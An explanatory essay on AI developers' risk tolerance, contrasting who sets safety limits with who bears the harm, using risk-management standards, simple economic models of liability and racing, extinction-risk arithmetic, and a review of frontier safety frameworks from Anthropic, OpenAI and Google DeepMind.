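# Risk tolerance in AI when the people who set it are not the people exposed

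## Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Risk tolerance is the level of risk a person or organization will accept in pursuit of an aim. Every company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) has one, even if it isn't written down. Safeguards never remove every way a system could do harm, so somebody has to decide when the remaining risk is small enough. Much of the harm would fall on people outside the company, including users and people who never touch the product, many of them in other countries. These people seldom have any part in the decision. The same is true in older industries. For example, a dam's owner decides how often to inspect it, but the people in the valley below would be flooded if it failed.

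In October 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, set out his company's position to Politico, saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people having agency. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would not give up those gains for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He expects people to do far more good than bad with AI, but said he would not accept the gravest risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI. *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'* (Sunil, 2026) describes this limit a little more broadly, as a rejection of catastrophic risks as well as loss of control.

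OpenAI states its own belief ("we believe"), but the world does the accepting. That includes people who lose their savings to a scammer with a chatbot, though they may never have opened the product and nobody asked them. Altman does argue against concentrated control. He could see why some people consider AI so dangerous that a single lab ought to keep it and distribute the benefits to everyone else, but he called that approach "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Wide access gives choices to a great many users, but the scammer's target still has no choice about the scammer's access.

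Inside OpenAI, far fewer people decide. In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson reported by Fortune (2025), Altman said that philosophers and ethicists inform the rules for ChatGPT's behaviour but that he and the board ultimately settle them. "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said. He wants the rules to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view", and he conceded that nobody could get that balance perfectly right. Even a perfect average would not show that the people made worse off by a particular rule had agreed to it.

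### Risk, residual risk and thresholds

"Risk" has several technical meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) separates five. The word can mean an unwanted event that may or may not happen (lung cancer), the cause of such an event (smoking), or the event's probability. Decision theorists also speak of a decision "under risk" when the person deciding knows the probabilities. The standard meaning in many disciplines is now the expected value, which is the probability of the event multiplied by some measure of its severity:

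risk = probability × severity

A one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill ten people comes to 0.01 expected deaths, whether the ten are the firm's directors or strangers on another continent.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) defines risk more loosely as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects. When a company assesses its own risks, those objectives are normally the company's.

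Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, which ISO calls "risk treatment". For a chatbot, treatment might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and monitoring for abuse. NIST writes that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". In the same passage, it expects the provider to document residual risks, which will inform end users about the possible effects of interacting with the system. But people harmed by someone else's use of the system are not end users, and may never see the document.

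A threshold is a stated level of risk, capability or failure at which a developer must act or stop. Tolerance is an attitude, and a threshold turns it into something other people can check. Official usage sometimes treats them as the same thing: Fraunhofer's *Risk Tolerance*, a collection of definitions, includes one from the US government's computer emergency team that describes risk tolerance as a set of "thresholds". NIST gives no number for AI. It advises organisations to halt development and deployment "in a safe manner" when a system is already causing severe harm or poses a catastrophic risk, and to resume only once they can manage the danger well enough. The organisation itself must judge when it has reached that point. In his remark to Politico, Altman similarly expressed a tolerance for scams and hacks and named loss of control as the stopping point, but gave no figure for either.

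### A "readiness to bear the risk"

The most widely borrowed definition of risk tolerance comes from ISO Guide 73, a 2009 vocabulary of risk management. IADC Lexicon's *Risk tolerance*, an entry in a drilling industry glossary, reproduces it as an organisation's or stakeholder's "readiness to bear the risk after risk treatment in order to achieve its ...". NIST adapted the wording for AI, defining risk tolerance as "the organization's or AI actor's" readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives.

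To "bear" a risk is an apt description for an investor who may lose the stake, or a manufacturer who runs an old machine and will have to pay for a new one. The word fits badly when the harm falls on others. A developer that releases a model knowing that some people will use it for fraud is showing readiness to let other people bear the harm, which is a different disposition from readiness to bear it oneself and needs a different justification. A company could be very cautious about its own losses and relaxed about everyone else's, and a single statement of "our risk tolerance" would hide the difference.

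NIST's definition of risk tolerance replaces ISO's "stakeholder" with "AI actor", which fits the people exposed to a risk slightly less well. ISO's term covers people who can be affected by a decision as well as those who can affect it, so under the 2009 wording a village below a dam could have a risk tolerance of its own. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the agency is now revising, uses the OECD's definition of AI actors as those who "play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". People who are only affected by a system have no such role. However, an appendix, *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks*, includes them under additional actors. The general public is last on that list, although NIST describes it as the group "most likely to directly experience" the effects of AI, good and bad. On a generous reading, then, the public could also have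 a tolerance in NIST's sense. But the framework's stated primary audience is the people who design, deploy, evaluate and manage AI systems, and where no established guidelines exist, NIST leaves it to organisations to define a reasonable tolerance.

The standards were written this way deliberately. ISO's *Risk management* (2022), a later edition of the vocabulary, covers "risks faced by organizations", and its introduction warns that some fields may need to supplement or replace its terms. The terms work well for a firm that wants to compare a cyberattack with a bad quarter. NIST put out a draft for comment on 22 October 2026 that serves this purpose. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes guidance for expressing technology risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can weigh them against other risks to the enterprise. In those terms,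 an injury to someone outside the organization counts only if it leads to a lawsuit, a setback to the mission or bad publicity.

Other official usage focuses less on the organisation. The US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon, which IADC Lexicon also reproduces, illustrates the term with a community whose risk tolerance may fall after a disaster. NIST itself acknowledges that communities' norms can influence tolerance, and that the people a system harms are not always its users. The term can therefore cover people outside the organisation, provided that anyone who states a risk tolerance for AI says whose tolerance it is and who would bear the harm.

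### Three roles and seven questions

The philosophers Hermansson and Hansson built a tool for this in 2007. They sort the people around a risky decision into three roles. The decision-maker sets the limit or chooses to go ahead, the beneficiary gains from the risk being taken, and the exposed are those on whom the harm would fall. One person can hold two of the roles, or all three. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026), in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, apply the model to a new type of nuclear plant and set out its seven questions, which run as follows in slightly simpler words:

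1. How far do the exposed benefit from the risk?
2. Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?
3. Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?
4. How far do the people who run the risk decide on it themselves?
5. Can the exposed get all the relevant information?
6. Are there exposed people whom nobody can inform or include?
7. Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure?

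On this list, information counts as relevant if knowing it would change what a person does about the risk. Compensation can look like a bribe, so some writers prefer benefits in kind to cash. The most obvious people nobody can include are those not yet born. A decision-maker who gains from other people's exposure may still decide well, but the public has a reason to trust the decision less. None of the questions requires a probability, which helps with a new technology whose accident rates nobody knows.

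Hansson (2018) later turned the model into a procedure in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*. The analyst first identifies everyone concerned and assigns them to the three roles, then divides the roles more finely and looks for ethically troubling combinations. In the last step, deliberation, the analyst weighs risk against benefit for each individual, examines how both are distributed, and considers people's rights and who has power over whom. This step also covers experts and journalists, who shape what others know about a risk. Hansson intends the procedure to supplement an ordinary analysis of probabilities and severities, not replace it.

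A motorcyclist riding alone on an empty road for pleasure decides to take the risk, enjoys the ride and would suffer any injury, so the seven questions have easy answers. They get harder if there is a passenger or a pedestrian. A dam owner who puts off repairs to the spillway saves money, while the people down the valley are exposed to the flood. If each choice carries a one-in-10,000 chance of one death, the two are equal in expected deaths. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, criticizes expected-utility reasoning in general for making no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a serious danger for some advantage and exposing another person to the same danger for the same purpose.

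Some valley residents may buy the dam's electricity and so benefit from it, while others get only the danger. Cheaper power might make the arrangement less unfair. The owner has the inspection reports, and the residents probably do not. Nobody can ask the children who will grow up there. If the owner moved into a house below the dam, the chance of a flood would not change, but the owner would now be exposed to the risk as well as deciding on it and benefiting from it. The neighbours might reasonably take the move as a sign that the owner trusts the dam, though they would still have had no vote on the spillway.

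An AI developer is more like the dam owner than the rider, but the people who benefit from its decisions and the people exposed to them overlap more. The company decides whether to release a model and earns money from it. A paying user benefits and is also exposed, say to bad medical advice, but has at least chosen to use the product. The target of an AI-written scam did not choose to be exposed to it, yet may benefit from the same model elsewhere, perhaps through a doctor who uses it. Hansson's weighing for each individual matters here because total benefits can exceed total harms while a large group comes out ahead and a smaller group only loses.

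The same roles apply when someone decides to hold a system back. A regulator that blocks a useful medical model is a decision-maker, and the patients who would have chosen to use the model are harmed by going without it. They can ask most of the same questions: whether anyone consulted them, what information they had, and whether the regulator benefited from caution that harmed them.

One weakness of the model is that it assumes the decision-maker is easy to identify. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand object that it overlooks institutions, meaning the rules, habits and forms of government within which people act. They contrast France, where the government owns the utility that runs the nuclear plants, with the United States, where many different companies run them. They separately discuss Indonesia, which has never run a commercial nuclear plant and is considering a never-before-built reactor design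 from a Singapore-based company. They ask whether most of the responsibility should lie with the company, the local government or the national energy assembly, and the model's three roles alone are not enough to settle this. In AI too, one firm may train a model, another build a product on it and a third sell the product abroad. NIST notes that outside suppliers' risk tolerances may not match those of the organisation that deploys the system.

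### Physical, financial and political exposure

Exposure can be physical (the chance of injury, illness or death), financial (the chance of losing money or income) or political (the chance of losing office, standing or a say in how things are run). People often have one kind without the others. For example, a dam owner who lives abroad has no physical exposure to a flood from the dam but may have a lot of money at stake.

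Even the financial risk can pass to someone else. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand point out that a nuclear accident costs more than the operator and its insurer can pay, so the state has to pay. After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government helped the operator, TEPCO, with compensation and decommissioning costs, which meant that taxpayers who lived nowhere near the plant had already been financially exposed before the accident.

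AI companies have political exposure. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI was one of four companies due to testify under oath before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. Altman accepts this kind of exposure when he invites others to hold him accountable, since he could lose his position or reputation. That gives him a reason to take care, but it would not repay anyone who lost their savings. The public faces a different political risk, which is that AI could concentrate influence in a few corporations, at the expense of everyone outside them. Altman told Carlson that he once worried about this but no longer expects it.

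Developers are also exposed to some of the risks they create. Scammers can target their staff's bank accounts and ageing parents. *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* records Altman describing the bad case as "lights out for all of us", which includes him. In remarks to Politico, he said which harms he would have the world accept (hacks, scams and misuse) and which he would not (loss of control). The first group would fall mostly on people outside OpenAI, while loss of control could also reach OpenAI's own staff. But loss of control is also the gravest of these harms, so a decision-maker with no stake at all might set the same limit.

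## How bearing only part of the harm changes the limit

Some simple arithmetic shows how much difference the decision-maker's own stake can make. Suppose a project brings people a total benefit B and has a probability p of doing them a total harm H. Both totals include the decision-maker. On balance the project is worth doing if the benefit is larger than the expected harm, that is, if B > pH. Dividing by H gives the highest probability of harm that society as a whole should accept:

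society's limit = B/H

The decision-maker gets only part of the benefit, b, and suffers only a share of the harm, s. A decision-maker who ignores everyone else's gains and losses will go ahead whenever b > psH, which gives a different limit:

decision-maker's limit = b/(sH)

Divide the second limit by the first and H cancels:

decision-maker's limit ÷ society's limit = (b/B)/s

A decision-maker's limit is too loose when its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm, and too strict when its share of the benefit is smaller. Someone who gets 5% of the benefit and suffers 5% of the harm has the same limit as society, even though the other 95% of the harm falls on other people as an externality.

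Suppose an AI developer is deciding whether to release a model that would bring the world a benefit of $10 billion, of which the developer would keep $2 billion. A disaster would cost $1,000 billion. Society's limit on the probability of disaster is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%. If the developer would bear 5% of the harm, it could lose $50 billion, so its limit is 2/50, or 4%. If it would bear only 0.5%, it could lose $5 billion, so its limit is 2/5, or 40%.

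| Developer's benefit (b) | Developer's share of harm (s) | Developer's limit | Society's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 40% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.2% | 1% |

Suppose the real probability of disaster is 3% and the developer would bear 5% of the harm. The developer expects to gain 2 and lose 1.5, so it releases the model. Everyone else expects to gain 8 and lose 28.5. If the developer's share of the harm were below 0.2%, it would have less than 2 to lose and would go ahead even if disaster were certain.

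The last row of the table shows the opposite error. The developer keeps a benefit of only 0.1, perhaps because it gives the model away, but would still bear 5% of the harm, so its limit falls to 0.2%. At a probability of 0.5%, it would refuse to release a model whose benefit to the world exceeded the expected harm by 5. A regulator can be in a similar position, because it earns nothing from a model it approves, but its officials may lose their jobs if the model hurts someone. Their private limit can therefore be close to zero however useful the model is.

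NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of work by the economist William Nordhaus, estimates that innovators in American business have kept about 2.2% of the total surplus from innovation since the Second World War. A developer that kept this share of the benefit would set too lax a limit if it bore less than 2.2% of the harm, and too strict a limit if it bore more. However, Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment. The people who run an AI company may also gain salaries, fame and influence, which would raise their private limit.

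### The judgment-proof problem

Courts can make a company pay for harm it does to others, but they can't make it pay more than it has. Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this changes behaviour. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. An electric company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can't lose more than its assets.

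In Shavell's model, an injurer gains b from an activity and spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would do harm H, the activity is worthwhile only when b > x + p(x)H. But an injurer with assets y, less than H, goes ahead whenever b > x + p(x)y. If we ignore the cost of care, the highest accident probability the injurer will accept is b/y. This is the earlier formula with y in place of sH, so the injurer's share of the harm is at most y/H. The developer that bore 5% of the harm could be a company with $50 billion in assets, and the one that bore 0.5% could have $5 billion.

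Now suppose the possible disaster would cost twice as much, $2,000 billion. Society's limit halves to 0.5%. The $50 billion company still can't lose more than its full value, so its limit stays at 4%. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, a larger one gives it no additional financial reason for caution.

Limited assets also affect how careful injurers are once they go ahead. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause, Shavell finds that those with few enough assets take no care at all. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where injurers can avoid liability entirely by taking proper care. But Shavell assumes that courts require exactly the right amount of care, which is hard to determine for a new technology. A careful company also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so a negligence rule can encourage too much of a risky activity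 even when companies have plenty of assets.

Injurers with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily either. If someone with $30,000 in assets bought full cover for a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, points out that large firms can also be judgment proof, meaning unable to pay all the damages they owe. It cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of the effect.

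A company's assets cap the share of the harm it can bear, but its actual share may be much lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the subject's consent, where the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a theoretical model of firms that care only about expected profit. As the liability these firms actually face approaches zero, they cut spending on checking their AI agents to the minimum and release agents that nobody monitors.

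### How rivals change the benefit

The private benefit b is how much better off the company would be going ahead than holding back, so it depends on what would happen if the company held back. A company without rivals might wait a year and keep all its customers. But suppose our developer would earn 2 from releasing its model, and would lose 3 of its existing business if it held back and a rival released first. Then b is 5, and if the developer bears 5% of the harm, its limit rises from 4% to 10%, even though the model's danger and total benefit haven't changed.

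Rivalry can also reduce b. If five companies sell similar models, they may cut prices until customers get nearly all the gains. NBER cites quick imitation as one reason innovators in computing and software may keep even less of the benefit than those in older industries. But fear of falling behind pushes companies to accept more risk, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those which put speed first. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 surveyed experts gave AI developers and governance bodies the main responsibility for most of the 24 risks covered. The paper interprets the experts' risk ratings to mean that those responsible face competitive pressure against precaution, but the survey didn't measure how companies respond to rivals.

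A rival also changes how much harm the company can prevent by waiting. If a competitor will release a tool next month that is equally useful to scammers, holding back protects victims for only a month. Every company in the market could make this argument, and each might be right about its own decision even though together they cause the harm.

### What the formula leaves out

Reputation is one factor this calculation leaves out. If a disaster would cost the developer another 50 in lost customers on top of 50 in damages, its limit falls from 4% to 2%. But the threat of losing customers lowers the limit only if the company would survive the disaster, since a bankrupt company would lose no further business from a damaged reputation.

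A developer's concern for other people also changes its limit. Suppose it cares about a dollar of other people's gains or losses as much as five cents of its own. It then values the benefit at 2.4 and the harm at 97.5, so its limit falls from 4% to about 2.5%. If it cared about everyone equally, its limit would be society's 1%. For the overly strict developer that keeps only 0.1, the same amount of concern raises the limit from 0.2% to about 0.6%, because it now counts some of the good the model would do for others. The five-cent figure is made up, and experiments in which people choose risks for others give a better idea of how people behave.

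The formula also treats the probability as known. A limit of 1% is hard to apply if nobody can tell a 1% risk from a 4% one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a drug. The economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and whose average was above 10%. When estimates are this uncertain, a company that wants to go ahead can choose one below its limit.

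Finally, H is a total, so the formula gives the same limit however the harm is distributed. A harm of $1,000 billion could be a loss of $125 for each of 8 billion people or $1 million for each of a million people. If those million people got no benefit from the model, the highest risk they would accept for their own sake would be zero.

### If everyone dies, the developers die too

One objection is that this can't apply to extinction, because the people who build AI would die along with everyone else. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers this objection and the cynical answer that developers may assume someone else will build the technology if they don't, so they might as well get rich first. The supplement adds that such explanations often oversimplify real psychology.

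Bankruptcy can't protect anyone from death, as the reply says, but a shared death makes the limits equal only if people also share the benefit equally. If extinction harms 8 billion people equally, a founder suffers one part in 8 billion of the harm, so the founder's limit matches society's only if the founder also gets one part in 8 billion of the benefit. A founder who expects ten times the average person's benefit would have a limit nearly ten times as high, as long as the risks are small. (Since nobody enjoys the benefit if everyone dies, the exact limit is b/(b + sH), which makes little difference when the limit is small.)

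Jones uses a value of around $10 million per life, as US agencies do when they set safety policy. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per person of about $85,000. For the United States as a whole, AI would have to bring benefits worth more than a year of GDP to justify a 1% risk of extinction. An engineer who put the same value on their own life would need only $100,000 in personal gains to accept that risk. A rich founder would probably put a higher price on staying alive, but the founder's gains could also be much larger.

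AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) similarly argues that the personal downside of the risk can be small next to the benefits, even for someone who cares unusually much about humanity's future. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. One reason is that a purely selfish person wouldn't count the loss of all future generations.

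Self-interest can still justify a lot of caution. Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI's existential risk made sense in most of the scenarios he tried, even without giving any weight to future generations. The average across his simulations was over 8%. But in his model, a single representative person pays for the safety work and gets all the protection from it, whereas nearly all the protection from a company's spending goes to other people.

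A race can weaken self-interest further. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The winner takes a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π, and pays a cost I to deploy it. If the system is unsafe, both rivals suffer a catastrophe D. In the simplest case, where the loser gets none of the prize, their expected payoffs are:

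leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from a catastrophe, so its size does not affect a rival's choice between leading and following. With a prize of 10, an 80% chance of safety, a deployment cost of 1 and a catastrophe of 100, the leader expects to lose 13 and the follower 20. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, they expect to lose 193 and 200. Going first is better by 7 in both cases, although both rivals would have preferred that nobody deployed.

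This result depends on assuming that the other side will deploy anyway. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice before a race begins. In that model, rivals can all keep holding back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first. So the shared risk of death can deter a developer who thinks holding back will lead others to do the same, but it does little to deter one who thinks they will go ahead regardless.

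A developer has more reason to go first if it believes it is safer than its rival. If the leader thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, Tan's model adds D × (0.8 − 0.7) to the advantage of going first, where D is the harm from a catastrophe. That adds 10 when D is 100, and 100 when D is 1,000, so the worse the leader expects a catastrophe to be, the more reason it has to go first. Tan thinks the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have justified their work in this way, though they can't all be right about being the safest.

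### Why equally exposed people want different limits

Even if everyone faced exactly the same risk of extinction, they wouldn't agree on how much of it to accept. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows why wealth matters. He imagines AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs, with some chance each year of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile if the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life, which gives a limit on the yearly risk:

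limit = g/v

Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6 and the limit is about 1.7%.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. How quickly it rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 and the risk is 1% a year, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2 and the yearly risk is the same, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to start for either value of γ.

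The same formula gives different limits for rich and poor people. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice the average would accept only about 0.8%. Jones concludes that poorer people would be more willing to risk their lives for much higher living standards. However, these figures assume that everyone's consumption grows by 10% a year. A poor person whose country gets little of that growth has much less reason to accept the risk.

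Longer lives raise the limit more than money does. In a second version of the model, with a one-time risk and γ at 2, Jones finds a limit of 4.9% if AI only brings faster growth, and 29% if it also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The limit rises this much because an extra year of life keeps its value in this model, while an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has plenty.

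The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets much higher limits by counting years of life for people who are alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, a launch increases life expectancy when:

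(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If people gained only 20 years instead, the cut-off would be 33.3%, according to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. With this smaller gain, age makes a large difference. Gaining 20 years would be worth a risk of up to 67% for someone with ten years left, but only 25% for someone with 60 years left.

People should not necessarily accept a risk just because it raises average life expectancy. Bostrom notes that x can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would raise the average from 40 years to 42, but it is hard to imagine the people exposed agreeing to it. He also points out that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and his later models account for this reluctance.

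In those models, people can also wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. If people discount future years by 3% annually, the best wait grows to 2.6 years, because the centuries they hope to gain count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, people who discount the future may want to launch sooner.

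Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. People in poor countries are younger on average, but he thinks they can still expect to die sooner. If he is right, comfortable people in rich countries could set a limit that is too strict for those who most need the benefits. But he doesn't address whether the country that leads AI development would gain more than others, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

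People may also want something different from what is best for them under these models. Bostrom gives the example of an old person who would rather wait for the sake of a grandchild. Haggstrom, who is 58, replies to Bostrom's paper and another by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *full speed ahead*. He finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances, and writes that Amodei has more influence than just about anyone else on the race to superintelligence, and so on Haggstrom's chances of living to 65.

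## How AI developers set their limits and whom they ask

No large AI developer publishes a formula for how much risk it will accept. Several instead publish frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on the gravest dangers from their most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, lists twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in force since July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its approach to severe harm, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) adapts that approach to laws in California and the European Union.

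These policies cover catastrophes such as biological attacks, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The companies have other policies for most everyday harms, including the ordinary scams that Altman thinks the world should accept.

### Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk

A limit on risk might be "no more than a 1% chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people". To apply it, a developer would have to know how many people want to carry out such an attack, how often they would get past the safeguards, how much the model would help them, and how well their targets could defend themselves. Developers know little about most of this, but they can test what a model can do. So they set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that would make a model dangerous without extra safeguards.

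Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for that. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with only basic technical training, such as a science degree. OpenAI divides abilities into three tiers. In the top tier for cyberattacks, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks without human help.

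A capability threshold can stay the same while the risk changes. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, the expected number of successful attacks a year rises from 0.1 to 1 when 100 people try, and from 1 to 10 when 1,000 try. The harm also depends on who is attacked. A hospital with good backups may recover in a day, while one without them may lose its patients' records. The thresholds are the same for every country and language, even though a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

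Even a model's abilities are hard to measure. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold but can't prove that it has reached one, so the final decision is a "holistic judgment". Anthropic (2026) described a similar problem in its policy change log in February. The company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

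Anthropic has since redefined that threshold more than once. Under the current version, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold one. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI's help. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The change may well be sensible, but Anthropic both has to meet the limit and decides what counts as crossing it.

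### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place. Under its governance framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model until it has enough protection to bring residual risk down to "acceptable levels". It also treats a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule this out.

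Google DeepMind sets an earlier warning point, called an alert threshold. When a model reaches it, the company investigates and plans a response, usually added safeguards. If the model is still far from the real threshold and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. Once a model reaches the real threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse risks, Google requires a decision that safeguards are good enough before it releases a model outside the company, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further.

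Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. Under its original 2023 policy, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Since February 2026, the company has listed what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

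Anthropic's own plans can differ greatly from what it recommends for AI developers in general. For models that automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong case that even the most capable governments couldn't steal and misuse them. Its own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects and to monitor and test more closely. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its rivals, or if all of its rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In other situations, it says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

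*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The earlier promise was therefore weaker than many readers thought, but it gave outsiders a clear way to check whether the company had broken it.

Anthropic relies on regular Risk Reports rather than an automatic stop. It publishes one every three to six months, explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and publishes a separate analysis if it releases a much more capable model between reports. The company weighs benefits "to the world", not only its own profit, which brings its standard closer to the limit society would set than to the one a selfish firm would set. But total benefits can still outweigh total risks when some people only lose.

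### Who accepts the remaining risk

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision and then tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other companies' models.

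At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes the company's *Preparedness Framework* as making leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". Leadership can also decide without the committee, but the board can reverse leadership's decisions. This gives the board more formal power over an ordinary release than Anthropic's policy gives the Trust.

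Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it doesn't identify. An earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework named three internal councils, but Google removed the names in September 2025. An outside critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little external accountability.

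All of these decision-makers work for the company or sit on a body it set up. The people who would suffer the harm can't vote them out, and Google doesn't identify its decision-makers in its framework.

### Whom the companies consult

Anthropic usually seeks comments from outside experts. It must get a full external review only if a report covers models past the research-automation threshold and omits so much that readers of the public version couldn't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also ask for a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous abilities and can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic asks them to publish their views, including any disagreements, within 30 days, but they can't block a release.

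OpenAI says it "may" consult outside experts and other stakeholders. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Google says it involves outside parties "where required or appropriate".

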